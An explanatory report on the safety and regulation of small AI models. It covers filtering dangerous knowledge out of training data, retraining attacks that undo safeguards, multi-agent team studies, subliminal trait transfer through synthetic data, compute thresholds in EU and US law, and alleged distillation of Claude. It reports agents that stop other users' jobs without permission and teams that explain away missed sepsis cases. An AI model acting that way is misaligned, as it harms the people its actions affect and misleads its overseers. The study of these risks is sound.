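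Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list. The strict version removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of all documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and restored almost half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

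The researchers tested the filtered models with a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this set, while random guessing scores 25%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't drop.

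Anyone can retrain a downloaded model, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this retraining far better than models with safeguards added after training. Attackers can typically undo those safeguards within several hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. It failed quickly even when the extra training text had nothing to do with biology.

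But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the original training text, and a determined group could use more. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computing power. The harmless benchmark and its training documents were part of a collection that cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone supplies later. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked when the researchers combined retraining with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a passage could also read it without a model. Still, this limitation matters especially for a small reasoning core, which relies on looking things up, so filtering protects it only as long as the dangerous material is hard to find.

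Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than tendencies. Two other groups removed toxic and other harmful text from their training data, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise knowledge to answer a technical question but not to be abusive.

Developers can filter the training text of large models too, so filtering isn't really an argument for small size. But it is easier when a model has a narrow purpose. The maker of a coding specialist could leave out almost all biology, while the maker of a general model has to keep medicine in and decide which other biology to remove.

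### General ability that nobody tests

The services in Drexler's account could also become a safety problem as a group. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents. None of the agents would be general, but they would pass each task to whichever one does it best. Companies would have a reason to build such networks whenever specialists cost less than a frontier model.

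Safety tests usually examine one model at a time, so the network as a whole might become dangerous without anyone noticing. This could happen suddenly, because a better orchestrator would make the network more capable without any change to its models. There is probably room for such a jump, since even the best routers Lu and colleagues tested fell well short of a perfect one.

Experiments on groups of models, such as Kim and colleagues', give this hypothesis only limited support. A patchwork of small models could do without emergent abilities, but it would need specialists for every kind of work and a reliable way to combine them.

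Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping agents in a controlled market, separated from the open internet. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and automatic brakes would slow the market if activity surged. Monitors would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents could solve and look for agents forming stable, closely connected clusters. They suggest that such a system might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because visible transactions are easier to regulate than a model's hidden reasoning.

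That would be an advantage for many models over one if agents stayed inside the market, but someone running an open-weight model at home might operate outside it. Using many models also wouldn't necessarily spread power more widely. Tomašev and colleagues warn that whoever has the best systems for orchestrating agents could gain a disproportionate economic advantage. If one company's orchestrator directed a thousand small models, that company would still be in control.

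People can also combine models deliberately. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people can misuse models together even when each is safe alone, so testing them one by one isn't enough. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten models can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and twenty can form over a million.

### When safety is nobody's job

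A team of models can behave less safely than one of its members even when nobody is trying to misuse it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of copies of the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

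No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and meet the cost target, so the agents had to choose which to prioritize. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Even if the other 73 patients went home at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient, above the target.

Each team had a manager, who divided the program into eight parts, and eight programmers, who couldn't message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

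A second task was to write a news recommender that attracted readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't use the model's general ability, or its results on another task, to predict how safe a team will be.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. The programmers focused on their own parts, so teams were less likely to test the whole program on real patient data. When an agent noticed missed cases, it was more likely to ignore them, explain them away or leave them to someone else.

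The next table compares other arrangements with the ordinary team, averaged over the five models. The first column gives the percentage-point gain in sepsis cases caught. The second gives the gain that remains after adjusting for whether any agent tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain | Gain not explained by these behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
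| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with a safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document setting out safety requirements for the whole system. The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. The manager wrote the document, which didn't lead to more testing but seems to have made the programmers more cautious in their own parts. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

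The statistical analysis alone can't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap, but the success of the safety lead makes this explanation more likely. It is weaker for the news recommender, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

The single agent and the team used the same model, so small size can't be to blame. The problem came from how the manager divided the work. It could still be worse with small models, which would probably need to divide a large program into more parts. A small model might also make a poor safety lead, since that job requires understanding the whole program.

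### Agents that work for different people

The agents in those teams shared a goal. But if models were cheap, many people would have their own agents, which would compete for the same appointments, budgets and computers. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served everyone with a team in which each person had a separate agent, across 77 scenarios of this kind.

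In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers needed their fixes added to a shared program before a deadline. In the third, a clinic was fully booked, so giving an urgent patient an appointment meant moving someone else's. Agents in the teams could message one another. The table gives the average result as a percentage of the best possible one.

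| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Shared program | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. A single agent honoured one user's special request, such as eating early because of medication, about twice as often as a team did.

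As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

Many of these problems had simple fixes. In the meal and trip scenarios, an agent often completed the order before reading a message about the special request. When Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5's failed attempts unchanged, 45.5% succeeded. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%. In the clinic, firmer instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on new information raised the Opus 5 team's score to 95.3%, well above the single agent's.

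So separate agents don't have to do worse, but someone has to be able to set the rules. A hospital can set them for its own booking system, but a network that grows without a plan may have nobody in charge. Some of the best remedies also put one agent or platform in charge of the rest, which reduces the decentralisation that made many small models attractive.

Copies of one model can also all make the same choice when they would do better to split up. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical prompts chose between two services without seeing one another's choices. They could have completed eight jobs by splitting up in the right proportions. When all nine chose the service with a record of recent success, they completed fewer jobs than if each had chosen at random with suitable odds.

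### Traits that pass through training data

Small models can also share faults without exchanging messages, because many of them learn from the same teacher models. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an unexpected way this can happen, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which a teacher model instructed to love cats continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers, then train a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers with the cat.

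The effect is easiest to produce when teacher and student start from the same model, and it may also depend on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest with additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found the effect only with low-rank training.

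The effect also depended on the surrounding text. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals when the prompt began with the same standing instructions as in training, and in 13% without them. Before training, the figure was 9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is fragile.

These conditions don't always apply, so developers can't rely on avoiding the problem by choosing a teacher unrelated to the student. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that traits can pass between models with different starting parameters, training text, sizes and architectures. Some of the students in that study learned by on-policy distillation, which developers already use to train small models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can also pass between different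 models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects, as they would for a small general model.

This matters for models trained on synthetic data because the usual filters check content, and a list of valid numbers would pass all of them. It also complicates Drexler's argument that a service can't pass on what it never learned. A developer who reads the training text can't be sure what the model will learn from it.

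It is unclear how serious the danger is, because Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, which are very different from a tendency to deceive users. Large models train on synthetic data too, but the strongest small models usually depend more on a teacher. If hundreds of small models learned from the same teacher, they could share a hidden fault even if different companies had made them, and using one to check another would offer less protection than it seemed to. Developers would do better to test how the finished model behaves and to choose a checker that learned from a different teacher.

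## Do safety rules aimed at large models still work if small ones catch up?

A government must decide which models are worth testing before it can require developers to test them for dangerous abilities or hidden faults. The EU, California and New York all chose training compute as the main trigger. This covers the largest models, but almost any model that fits on a consumer device falls below the stricter limits, however capable it becomes.

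### Why laws count training compute

Regulators would ideally judge a model by what it can do, but nobody knows that until the model exists. Developers can estimate training compute in advance because they have to reserve the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let them estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they expect to use. For example, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their top speed would take about 23 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. Developers can also use the 6ND formula.

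Compute is also a rough guide to general ability, because it rises with both a model's size and the amount of text used to train it. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but says it is the most suitable one for now.

### The thresholds in late 2026

The EU has two training-compute thresholds. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access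 to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning. Its law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers to disclose how they manage safety. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state rewrote it in March 2026 to follow California's law closely, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

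The EU may change its threshold. France and Germany want a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ within months, and the Commission had not committed to a change. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change the threshold. Raising it would spare developers of large models that are no longer exceptional, but it would also leave more capable models below the threshold.

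### How far below the threshold are small models?

Training Limite 1B, the small mathematics model, took 1.71 × 10²¹ FLOP. The EU's higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, is about 5,850 times that. The table compares Limite 1B with two general models, using the 6ND formula to estimate the compute for their main training runs.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10²³ | Compared with 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
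| Limite 1B | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 58 times lower | 5,850 times lower |
| phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 8.4 × 10²³ | 8 times higher | 12 times lower |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 69 times higher | 1.4 times lower |

The training counted for Limite would take about 960 hours on one H100 chip running at half speed. That would cost less than $2,000 at $2 an hour, and no regulator could track every purchase of that size.

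This hardly matters for Limite itself, because its skill is narrow and being good at contest mathematics isn't obviously dangerous. The Commission's guidelines exclude narrow models, such as a speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, even when they exceed the lower threshold.

The general models in the table are more of a concern. A model with 30 billion parameters would reach the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP only after training on about 56 trillion tokens, roughly one and a half times Qwen3's 36 trillion. Small general models can therefore improve a great deal without reaching the threshold. By the earlier estimates of lag, an ability that first appears in a frontier model may appear about a year later in a model that runs on a single gaming card.

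Regulating only the leading models makes sense if an ability is dangerous mainly while it is new and nobody has prepared for it. If the ability stays dangerous, for example because it helps people make weapons, the law also has to cover the models that acquire it later.

The AI Act mostly judges models against the current frontier. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission says this level can change. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, but only if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A small model that caught up with last year's frontier models might therefore not qualify, even if those models did.

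### Should the teacher's compute count?

Limite's figure leaves out the compute used to train its teachers, which the Commission's guidelines say developers need not count. When checking a model against the higher threshold, however, developers must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data they throw away. If a developer generates 100 solutions and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The compute used to generate public synthetic data doesn't count, because it may be impossible to tell that data from other public text.

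Counting the compute used to generate its synthetic data raises Limite's total by only about 9%. Its main teacher, a model with 3 billion parameters, generated about 26 billion tokens, which took roughly 2 × 3 × 10⁹ × 26 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Counting the teachers' training would greatly increase Limite's total. One teacher was Qwen3-32B, and a second of similar size could take the total past 10²⁵. A model with a billion parameters, trained almost entirely on mathematics, would then face the same duties as a frontier model.

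Inherited compute is also a poor guide to what a student can do. DeepSeek-R1's students with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters would inherit the same amount from their teacher, but the larger one is far better at mathematics. And a developer that trains on a closed model's answers usually can't find out how much compute the model's owner used to train it. It is therefore reasonable for the Commission to exclude inherited compute when measuring models, but the exclusion lets a developer use a teacher to make a model more capable without getting much closer to the threshold.

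The rules differ for a developer that starts from someone else's parameters, because the compute used to train those parameters does count. But a company that adapts an existing model usually doesn't take on a provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it takes on those duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 1.5 billion parameters that took 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A company could adapt this model using about 30 times the compute of Limite's whole training and stay under that one-third limit.

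New York's original law, signed in December 2025, covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Even that law would not have covered a model as cheap as Limite.

### Is compute still a useful first filter?

In 2024, Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data and training methods let small models outperform much larger ones. Progress in small models since then supports this. A fixed threshold corresponds to a higher level of ability each year. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP three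 years from now would be as capable as one trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different problem in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). The thresholds don't count the compute a model uses to answer, even though it can improve performance, as it did for Limite. They also don't count the extra work done by a group of models that are each below the limit. Ord also points out that using a lot of compute to answer makes the best performance expensive, which limits how many people can get it from a downloaded model.

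Regulators also depend on developers to report their own compute. In a November 2026 open letter, several civil-society groups asked the EU to build the capacity to check these figures (described in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Defenders of thresholds reply that compute is only a first filter for deciding which models to test more closely. The EU's system partly works that way. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, often before training has finished. The provider can then use test results to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

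This defence works better against the complaint that some large models are harmless than against the complaint that some small ones may be dangerous. A provider has to come forward if its model exceeds the threshold, but someone else has to notice an unusually capable model below it. Compute still separates the most capable general models from others of the same generation fairly well, so it is a reasonable way to find the frontier. But compute thresholds do little to control an ability once other developers know how to reproduce it.

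### Distillation without permission

Developers can also distil a frontier model even if its owner forbids it. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing so on a large scale in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It counted over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the requests concerned coding, tool use and reasoning. It said DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which can provide the rewards for reinforcement learning.

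The next day, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) included no reply from the three companies but described scepticism online. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

It is unclear how much the companies gained. Anthropic says that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China went further in a joint investigation in November, attributing "much" of China's apparent progress to those abilities. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question because it competes with these companies. The best evidence would be a comparison of the same model trained with and without Claude's answers, but nobody outside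 the companies could run it.

The number of exchanges is only a rough guide to how much they could affect a model. DeepSeek trained its R1 students on 800,000 samples, so MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be plenty if the company used most of them. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of samples it used for the R1 students. But Jin and colleagues got strong results in mathematics from only 5,000 well-chosen solutions, so 150,000 exchanges could have helped with a narrow skill.

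Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is probably true, but users can already remove an open-weight model's safeguards with a little extra training. Distillation may matter more for how quickly it spreads ability. A company can use a closed model's answers to improve a large open-weight model, and makers of small models can then use the open-weight model as a teacher without breaking anyone's terms of service.

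The US response has been mostly warnings, proposals and technical defences. In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). By mid-October, the government had not restricted exports to any company over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*), though Anthropic had made it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. In November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which was still pending.

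People also disagree about what distillation means for US limits on chip sales to China. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) suggests that distillation could make the limits less effective, because Chinese developers can draw on American models' abilities. Anthropic argues that it makes the limits more important, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Both can be true of large models, but neither applies to a model like Limite, which needs hardly any chips and learned from teacher models that anyone can download.

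The House report recommends penalties for illicit extraction, but it also recommends support for an American open-weight alternative to the Chinese models. If that effort succeeded, makers of small models everywhere would gain another good teacher model.

### What does restricted release buy?

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders a head start over attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, performed about as well on computer-security tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, which gives an idea of how long such a head start lasts. The result puts GLM-5.3 close to the best closed models at the time Anthropic announced Mythos, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos.

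Only part of that time is useful. Suppose the lead lasts six and a half months, a typical repair takes one month, and most users take three more months to install it. Then only flaws found in the first two and a half months will be fixed for most users before attackers catch up.

Publishing a security fix can also reveal the flaw. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. Getting fixes to users faster may therefore be worth as much as extending the lead by a month or two.

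Small models usually reach a given level of capability later than large open-weight ones, which gives defenders a second, weaker period of protection. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs expensive hardware, so many people use it through hosting companies, which can refuse a customer or notice an attack. When someone runs a small model at home, no hosting company is there to do either.

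Restricting a model's release can't prevent others from developing the same ability, so its value depends on what people do in the meantime. The extra time is most valuable when defenders can fix a problem permanently, as with a flaw in a program. It helps less when the defence takes years to build, as with better protection against new diseases.

### Rules that don't depend on size

A capability-based trigger would apply extra rules to any model, large or small, that could do something specified in advance, such as give substantial help with making a biological weapon. The rules would still apply to models with that ability after the most advanced models could do more. But nobody can test a model until it has been trained, and someone who downloads it can change it after testing.

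There may also be too many models to test. In 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cited an Epoch AI count of at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP. An analysis cited on JD Supra projected only about 30 above 10²⁶ by 2027. Regulators couldn't realistically test every model as cheap as Limite. They could get much of the benefit by testing the open-weight models that others most often build on or learn from, whatever their size, but they would miss abilities that models derived from them gained in later training.

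Rules on how AI is used avoid the problem of measuring models, because they apply to what an organisation does with AI, such as screening job applicants, whatever the model's size. The EU's rules for high-risk systems work this way, but the July amendments delayed them. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), some will apply from December 2027 and the rest from August 2028. Such rules work best on employers, hospitals and other organisations that authorities can identify and fine. They do much less to stop anonymous attackers, who are already breaking the law.

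Testing whole systems would address the risk that a network of models can do what none of its members can do alone. Testers would examine the finished system, including its orchestrator, its tools and the compute it normally uses to answer, and would repeat the tests when any of these changed. Because the tests would account for that compute, they would also address most of Ord's objection.

Responsibility is hard to assign when a system combines models from several makers. The July amendments put the EU's AI Office in charge of most systems in which one company makes both the general-purpose model and the product built on it. A company that combines five small models from five makers generally falls outside that arrangement, and each maker could truthfully report that its own model is below every threshold.
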